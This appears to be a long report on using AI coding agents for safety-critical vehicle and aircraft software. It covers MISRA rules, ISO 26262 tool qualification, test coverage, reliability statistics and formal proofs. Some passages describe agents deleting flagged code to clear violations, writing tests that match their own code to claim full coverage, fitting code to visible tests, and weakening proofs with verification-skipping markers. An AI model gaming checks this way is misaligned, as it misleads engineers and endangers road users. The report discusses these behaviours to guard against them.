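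### Coding rules and AI-written code

ISO 26262 requires coding guidelines, and the best known come from MISRA, originally the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association. Its rules ban parts of C and C++ that are legal but easy to get wrong. One rule in the 2008 edition for C++ forbids automatic conversion between signed numbers, which can be negative, and unsigned ones, which can't. For example, the closing speed to the car ahead is negative when that car is pulling away. If the program stores a closing speed of −5 in an unsigned 16-bit variable, it becomes 65,531, and the braking software calculates that a crash is imminent.

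A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, can check many of the rules. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) explains that MISRA C's mandatory rules allow no exceptions, its required rules allow exceptions with a justification, and its advisory rules are recommendations. A program can follow every rule and still be incorrect, for example if its braking function always returns "don't brake".

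For *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer asked five free chatbots in June 2025 to write programs that compute checksums, which are numbers used to detect corrupted data. Umer's prompt asked for full compliance with MISRA C++, but none of the programs complied.

| Chatbot | Lines | Violations | Compiled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | No |
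| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

The violation counts are weak evidence of how dangerous the code is. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data, and only one violation of a required rule was in the checksum code itself. ChatGPT fixed that violation when Umer pointed it out. Each chatbot wrote only one program, so the ranking could also change on a second try.

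These models are now old, and researchers have since tried to reduce the violations. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* has a much stronger design, with four models tested on 26 C++ tasks and 20 runs per condition, and it uses the 2023 edition of the rules. But even an 83 percent reduction would leave someone to deal with 17 of every 100 violations.

Agents are also known to remove violations by deleting the code that contains them. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on ten projects outside the car industry. A separate tool checked the code against each project's rules and gave the agent one chance to fix any violations. To guard against deletion, the tool also warned the agent if a newly added file had disappeared. A vehicle team would need a similar safeguard, since deleting a plausibility check on the radar data might reduce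 the number of reported violations while making the car more dangerous.

Some coding rules become unnecessary in a different programming language. *MISRust* (2026) found that 111 of the 179 guidelines in MISRA C++:2023 apply unchanged to Rust, and that Rust enforces almost half of those automatically. A team that lets an agent write Rust would have fewer rules to check, but ISO 26262 calls for coding guidelines, and Rust doesn't yet have an established set.

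### When AI code scores better than human code

The most realistic study of AI-written vehicle code comes from the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO and Amazon Web Services. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite 822 functions from AUMOVIO's production software. The models received each function's name, inputs, documentation and the full text of its requirements. The researchers counted violations of rules inspired by MISRA and AUTOSAR, a standard architecture for car software.

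| Average violations per function | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with rules in the prompt | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B also trained on selected AUMOVIO code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with rules in the prompt | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| AUMOVIO's production code | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

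Every model's C code had fewer violations than the engineers' code already used in cars, but Zinovyeva and colleagues warn against concluding that the models' code is better. Their checker searches for text patterns in one function at a time, so it reports a violation when a function uses a memory address without first checking that it is valid, even if the calling function has already checked it. The models added these checks everywhere and scored well. In a small control unit, the extra checks take up memory and make it harder to calculate the longest time the code could take to run.

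The study also didn't compile the functions, run them or test whether they met their requirements, so it is evidence about style and a fairly weak test of safety. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better on all of these measures.

Nine AUMOVIO developers also used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. Only one said that its code always followed the rules. More developers named the code-checking tool as their most used than any other, though it was only one vote ahead of writing and editing. They also ran it on human-written code. AI tools may help developers check code, a task that the coding benchmarks hardly measure.

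### Adaptive cruise control with checks in the loop

Another experiment from June 2025 did run the code. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, write an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The program went through a series of automatic checks, and the model got the errors back and tried again. The researchers withheld the details of failed unit tests so that the model couldn't simply fit its code to the tests.

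Over three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass every check. Of those, eight went to passing the unit tests, 4.3 to passing the style check with MISRA rules, and the rest to getting the code to compile and have the right structure. The same model scored 88.4 percent on HumanEval, which tests short functions, and GPT-4o scored only slightly higher. The model therefore wrote most short functions correctly on the first try but needed many attempts at one small vehicle function, although the vehicle function also faced stricter checks.

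The three finished programs then drove a simulated car behind another whose behaviour varied at random. They kept a distance of about 10 metres, mostly between 8 and 12, and stayed within the braking limit of 5 metres per second squared. The researchers chose the 10 metres themselves. That gap gives the driver one second to react at 36 kilometres an hour, but only a third of a second at 108, which is far too little. The programs passed because they met their specification, and the automatic checks could not show whether that specification was adequate for a motorway.

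This approach has since become more elaborate. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) lists studies in which GPT-4o wrote emergency braking code, but in Python for the same simulator, not for a car's control unit. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026) describes a workflow in which the language model writes only the code for each function. A conventional program uses a formal model, which engineers can validate, to generate the code that connects the functions. Testers can then concentrate on the functions. For emergency braking, this would reduce the risk of a mismatched signal between radar and brakes, but the decision to brake would still need thorough tests.

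### How much of the code the tests exercise

Structural coverage measures how much of a program its tests exercise. Suppose the car should brake fully if it has confirmed an obstacle and either a collision is less than a second away or the driver is already braking hard. In C, the decision could be:

```c
if (obstacle && (imminent || driver_braking)) {
    full_braking();
}
```

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line, and one test that triggers the brakes is enough. Branch coverage requires each decision to go both ways, which takes a second test. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. In this example, that takes four tests, covering four of the eight possible combinations of conditions.

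| Test | Obstacle | Imminent | Driver braking | Full braking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, tests 1 and 3 only in whether a collision is imminent, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether the driver is braking. Tests 1 and 2 alone would achieve full branch coverage, but they would also pass if the programmer had written only `if (obstacle)`. Test 3 reveals that mistake, which would make the car brake fully for every obstacle it detects.

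ISO 26262 highly recommends statement coverage for ASIL A and B, branch coverage for B to D, and MC/DC for D. Lower coverage can be acceptable, but the team has to explain the gaps. ProgramBench's hidden tests ran about 80 percent of the original programs' lines on average, so a team with similar coverage would have to explain why about 20 percent of its lines were never run.

Tests with full coverage can still miss a fault. If the programmer forgets the driver's braking and writes `if (obstacle && imminent)`, tests 1, 2 and 3 give complete MC/DC for the faulty code. Only a test written from the requirement would include the fourth case. This is a particular risk when an agent writes both the code and its tests, because it can write tests that match its code and report 100 percent coverage. Even good tests check only some inputs and timings, so teams may add mathematical proof for small,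 critical parts.

### Qualifying a tool whose output varies

Engineers use tools such as compilers, test programs and now AI agents, and a faulty tool can put a fault in a car or fail to report one. ISO 26262 therefore requires them to assess whether an error in each tool could introduce a fault or let one through and, if so, how likely another step in the process is to prevent or detect the error. This assessment determines the tool confidence level (TCL). If the tool can't do any harm, or if later steps would very probably catch its errors, it gets TCL1 and needs no qualification. Otherwise, it gets TCL2 or TCL3, and the team has to justify its trust in the tool.

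The team can justify relying on a tool by citing a record of successful use, assessing how the vendor developed it, or testing it systematically. It can also choose a tool that the vendor developed to a safety standard. These methods suit a compiler, which should give the same result whenever it gets the same input, but they suit language models badly. A good record may stop applying when the vendor updates the model, and the model may fail a test that it passed earlier.

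ELISA, a project that promotes the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, makes this objection in *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a June 2026 workshop. The slides describe probabilistic output as a poor fit for qualification and conclude that a person has to remain involved until the standard changes. A team could freeze the model's version and settings to get more repeatable output, but the tool might repeat the same mistake, and a small change in the request could still produce very different code.

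Variation in the agent's output matters much less if the agent only writes code. Human programmers' code varies too, and they don't have to be qualified as tools. Once the agent has finished, the file is fixed, and the team can review, analyse and test it like any other. If those checks are strong and independent of the agent, the team can argue for TCL1, which would let it check the output instead of qualifying the agent.

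That argument fails if the agent also does the checking. Suppose one copy of the agent writes the braking code, a second reviews it, and a third writes the tests. All three may misread the requirement in the same way, for example by assuming that the closing speed can't be negative. An AI reviewer that finds a fault in one run and misses it in the next is then a safety problem, because no later step would catch the fault. For this reason, Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend keeping the checker independent of the generator.

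*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes a largely automatic process in which AI tools write the design, code and tests, and conventional tools check the results with static analysis and coverage measurements. Slotosch claims that this would leave people very little to do, but he calls the idea primarily theoretical. The faulty braking condition shows that code can pass both checks and still omit a requirement, so people would still have to check the requirements and tests.

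Engineers have a better way to check code from conventional generators. They draw the control system as a diagram that a computer can run, and the generator translates it into C. According to MISRA (2025), ISO 26262 requires back-to-back testing, in which the diagram and the generated code receive the same inputs and must give comparable results. The diagram is an oracle, like the original program in ProgramBench. An agent usually starts from a written requirement, which can't be run. A team that already has such a diagram could test the agent's code against it in the same way.

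### The rules for aircraft

DO-178C, the corresponding guidance for aircraft software, assigns levels from A to E according to how serious a failure would be, with A the strictest. It requires statement coverage at level C, and adds coverage of every decision's outcomes at level B and MC/DC at level A. At level A, engineers must also examine machine code that they can't trace to the source code, because the compiler could have added behaviour that source-level tests miss.

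The rule for flight software tools is similar to the one for cars. A tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. An agent could therefore draft flight software without being qualified if engineers did all the usual reviews and tests. This would save only the drafting work, which may be a small part of the total.

### What standards bodies, regulators and companies say

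Parasoft, which sells code-checking tools, says that the 2025 edition of MISRA C treats AI-written code like handwritten code, according to DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard*. AI-written code therefore shouldn't get the relaxed rules that apply to conventional code generators. For example, programmers shouldn't use names that differ only in similar characters, such as the letter l and the digit 1, but this doesn't matter in generated code that nobody reads, according to eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*. People have to read an agent's code, so it makes sense to apply the strict rules to it.

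ISO is still developing its position. It lists a draft third edition of the software part of ISO 26262, to replace the 2018 edition. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions expected the new edition in 2027, with updates on AI. Another draft, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's slides *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026). The slides also list an aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, as planned for the end of 2026.

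The consultancy LHP advises companies to work out the tool confidence level for each use of AI, and not to assume TCL1. It also says that AI-generated material doesn't count as evidence for a safety case by default, and that assessors have begun to ask who or what produced each document. This is the reading of one firm that sells engineering services, but it is consistent with the rules on tools.

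Regulators have mostly looked at AI that operates inside vehicles, rather than AI that writes their software. A United Nations group on vehicle rules is preparing a reference document on AI in cars' safety systems, such as models that recognise pedestrians. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29*, the group has asked for more time, until June 2027. The document may not cover ordinary code written by an AI agent. However, GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group's draft lists poor documentation and traceability among the risks, and these would also affect AI-written code.

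In a 2025 poll by Petrovic and colleagues, all nine respondents, seven of them from industry, already used generative AI, mostly for code. Only one used it for requirements, perhaps because companies don't want to send confidential requirements to outside services. The poll was small and covered the researchers' own partners. According to the AUMOVIO study, qualified engineers must review everything the assistant produces.

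### Toyota and the argument over code quality

The Toyota dispute shows how engineers and lawyers may use this evidence after an accident. NASA's report was more cautious than the government's 2011 announcement that there was no electronic cause. NASA wrote that the lack of proof of an electronic cause did not rule one out, because the system was too complex to test completely.

In the 2013 trial in Oklahoma, Michael Barr, an embedded software expert whose team had spent far longer examining the code, testified for the people suing Toyota. According to Dunn's report of the trial, Barr told the court that the software was defective and could cause unintended acceleration. He described how corrupting a small piece of memory could stop one of the program's tasks, and argued that the car's safeguards would not reliably detect the failure.

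Much of the testimony was about code quality. Barr's team counted more than 80,000 violations of MISRA rules and about 11,000 global variables, which any part of a program can change. It also found 67 functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 50. The one that calculated the throttle angle scored above 100, higher than Claude Opus 4.7's main function in SlopCodeBench.

These numbers don't prove that the software caused the crash. A program can break thousands of style rules and still work, as Umer's results for ChatGPT suggest on a much smaller scale. But tangled code with many shared variables is hard to test, so Toyota could not easily rule out the fault Barr described. The jury found against the company, which settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. NASA had looked for a demonstrated cause, while a civil jury only has to decide what is more likely than not.

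A company that used an agent to write its braking code could face the same questions, and new ones about which model wrote the code, what instructions it had and who checked the result. Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend recording the prompts, the model versions and the checking tools' reports. Without those records, the company might be unable to explain ten years later why a particular line of code is there, though keeping them would not make the brakes safer.

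## Rare failures: what testing can show and what proof adds

NASA could not test Toyota's throttle software completely, and almost no program that large can be tested completely. Engineers can only test a program on a sample of the possible inputs and estimate how often it might fail on the rest. Even if it passes every test, it could still fail far too often for a car or an aircraft.

### What a perfect score still allows

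Suppose a program fails on a share p of all inputs, and a tester picks n inputs at random. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the tester looks for the p at which such a record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result, called the rule of three, is that after n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

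An agent that solved all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified could therefore still fail on up to 0.6 percent of similar tasks. A single failure would raise that limit to about 0.9 percent.

The rule also applies to operating time. If failures occur at a constant rate, t hours without one give an upper limit of about 3/t failures an hour. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour (one in a billion hours), a tester needs about 3 billion failure-free hours, which one unit running continuously would take about 340,000 years to complete.

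### What the targets apply to

Engineers do set targets this strict. The table gives examples from *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) and the later review *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011).

| System | Target |
|---|---|
| Civil transport aircraft | Fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions an hour, excluding software faults |
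| Processor for urban trains | Failure probability below 10⁻¹² an hour |
| Air traffic control computer, United States | Unavailable for less than about 3 seconds a year |
| Protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant | At most 10⁻⁷ failures per demand |
| Protection system of a proposed British EPR reactor | At most 10⁻⁹ failures per demand |

The aircraft figure is less extreme than it looks. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in any one critical system, and each aircraft has many of these systems.

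The aircraft target excludes software faults because they are systematic, not random. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sets failure rates for safety functions, not for the code alone. ISO 26262 and DO-178C set no failure rate for software and call for evidence of how a team developed and checked it. These standards therefore do not require a team to show by testing that its code fails less than once in a billion hours.

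A failure rate for software can still be meaningful. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a program's inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world, so an unchanging fault causes failures at unpredictable times.

Littlewood and Strigini think that regulators should not exempt software from numerical targets when they quantify other risks. They also doubt that evidence about the development process can show that software meets such targets. In 2011, they wrote that users of IEC 61508 still had not agreed on how reliable a system is if its developers follow the standard's recommended practices.

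### Why more testing does not reach them

Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. With one unit on test, engineers would wait more than a million years on average to see the first failure, and with 10,000 units they would still wait 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. If that trend continued and the program processed ten inputs a second, it would meet the flight target after 23 repairs. But finding the last of those 23 faults would take about 340,000 years because it would cause failures so rarely.

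The same pattern appears in data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean record is worth to someone who starts with no other knowledge of the program. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is:

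t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99 percent chance of running another ten hours without one, a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000, and a 0.1 percent chance of running another million.

### Using other evidence

Most engineers have other knowledge to draw on, and may know that the same team has built similar systems successfully. Littlewood and Strigini estimate how much confidence such a record justifies. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes in 20 projects, that chance is about 95 percent, which leaves a considerable risk that the next system falls short. The calculation also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones.

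Products in use accumulate far more hours than any test laboratory. A million cars driven for 300 hours a year would accumulate 3 billion hours in a decade. But the people in and around those cars would bear the risk while the manufacturer collected the evidence. A software update would also make the earlier hours weaker evidence, because it could introduce a new fault. Even after a long good record, a system can fail badly. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

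Simulation avoids the danger to road users, and faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge this but note that the doubt is then about whether the test equipment and the oracle are correct. A billion simulated hours of braking won't reveal a fault that occurs only on ice if the simulator's model of grip on icy roads is wrong.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with Littlewood and Strigini's position, since they never claimed that one numerical limit applies to all software. They note that a nuclear protection system may need only a few lines of code and no operating system, whereas air traffic control depends on huge networks of programs.

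### Why benchmark tasks are a poor sample

The rule of three assumes that the tester draws independent inputs at random from the conditions of real use. SWE-bench Verified is far from such a sample, since almost half of its tasks come from Django. Each task also needed a known solution and a test, so the benchmark leaves out undiscovered faults.

The tasks are not independent either, since a model that misunderstands one part of Django may fail several tasks for the same reason. If the 500 tasks were only as informative as 50 independent ones, a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 6 percent, instead of 0.6 percent.

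A benchmark score measures how often an agent writes a bad change, while a failure rate per hour measures how often the finished program goes wrong in use. One bad change might affect every journey, and another might matter only when a sensor fails during heavy rain. A company can't convert the score into failures per hour without knowing which faults the agent leaves behind and how often drivers meet the conditions that trigger them.

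### Separately written programs that fail together

If no single program is reliable enough, a system could use N-version programming, such as running three programs and using the majority's answer. If each program independently fails on one input in a million, at least two fail together on only about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three inputs in a trillion. At one calculation a second, according to Butler and Finelli, the system's chance of failing in an hour would be about 10⁻⁸. If the failures aren't independent, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1 percent.

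*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile defence system. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then process a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, whereas Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have led to about 127 such cases.

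Programmers who never communicate can still misread the same sentence, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program has a 10 percent chance of failing on those and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1 percent of all inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate of one in a million that we would expect if their failures were independent across all inputs.

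*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Each of 23 models, spread across five harnesses, wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-test check. On a million new inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, while about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

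The 200-test check illustrates the rule of three. A program that passes all 200 tests could still fail on up to 1.5 percent of inputs, and the worst program that passed failed on 1.05 percent of the million inputs. For the 27 programs that never failed, the limit is three failures per million inputs. At that rate, a controller processing ten inputs a second would fail about once every nine hours.

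Many of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Under the specification, each program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Several programs instead calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents.

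Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, the worst program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been 173. Voting removed every failure in 68 percent of the groups. The other groups failed about 416 times on average, mainly because at least two of their programs had the same fault. Adding programs is therefore good protection against one bad program, but not against a shared misunderstanding.

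*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit on 224 contest-style problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43 or 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 percent when the same model wrote all the programs. Varying the prompts hardly helped, and the programs' failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, which matter most for safety. The 12 models were mostly small or old, so the percentages may differ for current ones. But a team that uses several copies of one model to write and review its braking code should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

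### What seL4 and CompCert prove

Formal verification avoids the sampling problem because a proof covers every input that the specification allows. The language Dafny, for example, has a built-in verifier. The following function limits the force that a braking program may request:

```dafny
method LimitForce(request: int, limit: int) returns (force: int)
  requires 0 <= request && 0 <= limit
  ensures force <= limit
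  ensures request <= limit ==> force == request
{
  if request <= limit { force := request; }
  else { force := limit; }
}
```

The `requires` line states what must be true before the function runs, and the `ensures` lines state what must be true afterwards. The first `ensures` line guarantees that the force never exceeds the limit, and the second guarantees that the function leaves any request within the limit unchanged. The verifier proves both guarantees for all whole numbers, while a test could try only a few.

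Larger programs take much more work to verify. The best-known verified operating system kernel is seL4, which is far smaller than Linux. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), seL4's developers proved that its whole C implementation matches a formal specification, which rules out crashes and undefined behaviour. Later proofs cover access control and the flow of information between programs.

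The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of C, or roughly 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, proving Linux's 32.4 million lines would take about 74,000 person-years. This comparison is rough because part of the seL4 effort went into reusable tools, while the many links between parts of Linux would make its proof harder. The seL4 team also had to assume that the compiler, the start-up code, a small amount of assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

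CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code prescribes, provided the source code has no undefined behaviour. The early version took about three person-years. The proof covers all valid source programs, whereas testers could compare the Claude agents' compiler with GCC only on particular programs. The proof does not cover some other tools in the chain, such as the linker that joins compiled files. Nor does it rule out mistakes in the source code. If a programmer leaves the driver's braking out of a condition, the compiled program will contain the same mistake.

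### Models that write proofs

AI could make proofs cheaper, and proof writing suits models because a conventional program can check the result. In contests, extra attempts help only if a judge identifies the right answer. A company can use a proof checker for the same purpose in its own work. A model that finds a valid proof on 14 percent of independent attempts would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one in 20 attempts. Unlike a second copy of the model, the checker also doesn't repeat the model's mistakes.

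Recent results vary widely with how much of the work the model has to do:

| Test | What the model writes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, original study | Missing proof hints in an existing program | About 68% |
| DafnyBench, newer models | The same | About 89% for the best model |
| DafnyBench, AxDafny | The same | 92.7% |
| VeriContest, GPT-5.5 | Rust code from a description | 92.18% |
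| VeriContest, GPT-5.5 | A proof for given Rust code and specification | 13.95% |
| Eleven Dafny problems, seven open models | A verified program from a plain description | 0% for five models, up to 54.55% for the best |

The first two rows come from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). The paper also reports that for about 96 percent of the programs, at least one of the newer models succeeded, so the models' failures on this task did not completely overlap.

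In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) let an agent revise its work using the verifier's error messages, and the agent completed 725 of DafnyBench's 782 programs. They report a lead of 6.5 percentage points over the best earlier result, but the lead over the 89 percent in the table is less than four points. DafnyBench supplies the program and its specification, so the agent only has to make the program pass verification.

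The VeriContest figures are from May 2026 and cover 946 contest problems. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof and could not revise it. Its low score shows that in May a leading model could write correct programs much more often than it could prove them correct on the first try. The score does not indicate what current systems can do, because *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), which reports it, presents a later approach.

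*From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) is the source of the last row. The models it tested also had to express the requirement formally. The best one, Gemma 4-31B, had up to five tries at each problem. The result covers only eleven problems, and none of the models was a leading commercial one.

*PROMISE* (2026) also tests models on 223 theorems from seL4 itself. These theorems are harder than contest problems because a model has to find and apply the project's earlier results, much as a coding agent has to understand an existing codebase. The seL4 developers also update the proofs as the code changes. If agents could do that reliably, a company could afford to verify code that it revises often.

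### How a small proved part could help

A team doesn't have to verify the whole system to benefit. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design with two channels, in which the second is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. For a system that fails only if both channels do, the calculation is:

chance of system failure ≤ (chance that the first channel fails) × (chance that the second has any fault)

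Suppose about 3,000 failure-free trials show that a complex shutdown program fails at most once in 1,000 demands. If engineers put the chance of any fault in a small backup program with a proof of correctness at 1 percent, they can multiply the two numbers to get a limit of one failure in 100,000 demands for the two programs together. Multiplying is valid because a fault-free backup works even on the inputs that are hard for the main program. The weak point is the 1 percent, which is a judgement and must include the chance that both programs have the same wrong specification.

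The design suits a reactor that either channel can shut down safely. Emergency braking is harder, because a second channel that can apply the brakes is also another possible source of unnecessary braking. An AI-written braking program might benefit more from a small, proved limiter on how hard and how long it can brake, but the limiter could prevent braking that the driver needs.

### What a proof leaves open

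The Dafny function above has a gap in its specification. Neither guarantee says what should happen when the request exceeds the limit, except that the force must not. A version that returns zero in that case would also pass verification, and the brakes would release when the driver pressed hardest. A third guarantee would close the gap:

```dafny
ensures request > limit ==> force == limit
```

An agent that writes both the specification and the program could leave this line out of the specification and the correct behaviour out of the program. Breen and colleagues found that verification and ordinary tests measure different aspects of generated code, so a team should use both. A person who knows how the brakes should behave also has to read the specification. It may be much shorter than the program, which would make it easier to review than all of the agent's code.

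An agent can also weaken the proof itself. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on how AI-written verified code can fail, cites the markers in Dafny that let code skip verification, accept a claim without proof or rely on outside code. These markers have legitimate uses, but a team should have a conventional tool reject any that the team has not approved.

Most proofs of this kind also don't cover how long the program takes to run. If a braking program takes half a second to calculate the right answer, a car going 108 kilometres an hour travels 15 metres in that time. Kästner (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, explains that the longest possible running time depends on the processor as well as the program, and that some processors make it impossible to guarantee a limit. He recommends choosing predictable hardware and proving a limit on the program's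 running time, instead of estimating the risk statistically. His employer, AbsInt, sells tools for this, but the advice fits a system that must never miss a deadline.

A proof of source code normally assumes that memory keeps its contents, but a hardware fault can break that assumption while a car is running. Such a proof would not have ruled out the memory corruption that Barr described in the Toyota trial. Engineers would still need memory that detects errors, an independent monitor and tests that deliberately introduce faults.

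In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem that qualified yet. They found that by 2011 the tools had improved but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. A company that lets agents write proofs could start keeping that record, which would give it some basis for the 1 percent figure in the two-channel calculation.

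## Testing an agent on the project itself

A team can measure how an agent does on its company's private code, with the company's tests and reviewers, because it already has past changes and people who know the code. A public benchmark can't measure this. The steps that take the least effort come first, so that the team can reject a poor agent before it gets near a running product.

### Sort the code by the harm it could do

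The team should first decide how much harm each part of the code could do if it failed. A vehicle project can use its ASILs, while other teams may need only a few broad groups. It helps to do this before seeing any results, since people could be tempted to move code into a less critical group after seeing a good score.

Scoring each group of changes separately also shows weaknesses that an overall average can hide. Suppose an agent gets 171 of 180 radio changes right but only 10 of 20 braking changes. Its overall success rate is 90.5 percent, although it fails on half of the braking changes.

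A file's name doesn't always show which group it belongs in. A brake controller's build script, which turns source code into a finished program, could leave out a safety check or change a compiler setting, even though it looks harmless. The team can test the grouping by tracing its most serious past faults to the files where they began. If any began in a file grouped as harmless, the grouping is wrong.

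### Replay past changes

In a replay, the team restores the code to its state before a past change, gives the agent the request that the developer received, and compares the agent's change with the developer's. The tasks then match the project's usual work in programming language, size and vagueness.

The team should draw the changes at random within each harm group. In its 2025 test on 18 issues, METR used only changes that came with many good tests, and it warns that such issues may be more clearly defined than most. A team that replays only its best-tested changes may therefore overestimate the agent, so it will have to write tests for some of the others.

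The model must not have seen the answers. The safest test uses private changes made after its training cutoff, in a copy of the project without later history or network access. Even then, the agent may find the answer in an internal wiki or a newer version of a library. Signs of a leak include names in the agent's code that developers introduced only later, and a much higher success rate on changes made before the cutoff.

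A faulty test environment can also make a score too low. To check for this, the team should run each original human patch in the same environment before the agent starts.

### Keep the deciding tests hidden

The agent may run the project's existing tests, as a developer would, but it shouldn't have access to the tests that decide its score. If it can read them, it can write code that handles only those cases.

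Hidden tests can be unfair, as the SWE-bench audits showed, so someone should compare each one with the original request. If several otherwise good patches fail the same test, the test is probably too narrow. If patches pass nearly all the visible tests but few of the hidden ones, the agent may be fitting its code to the tests it can see.

### Review patches without knowing who wrote them

Maintainers should then review the agent's patches mixed with the original human ones, without knowing which is which. Otherwise they may judge the agent's patches more harshly or more leniently. The human patches are a necessary baseline because maintainers in METR's merge study accepted only 68 percent of patches that their projects had already merged.

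Other details of that study are worth copying. METR sent out the patches in waves so that reviewers never saw two patches for the same issue in one wave. It asked reviewers how long each review took, how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves, and how confident they were. It also paid a bonus for reviews that other maintainers rated highly.

Reviewers may still recognise a colleague's patch or an agent's style, so the team can ask them to guess whether a human or an agent wrote each patch. With 60 human and 60 agent patches, random guessing would give about 60 correct answers, and more than 71 would suggest that the reviewers can tell them apart.

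### An invented example with 60 changes

Suppose a team replays 60 changes. The agent's patches pass the hidden tests in 48 cases, and reviewers accept 30 of those patches. A separate group then examines the 30 accepted patches and finds no serious defects. The separate check matters because the reviewers would already have rejected any patch if they had seen a serious defect in it.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
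|---|---|---|
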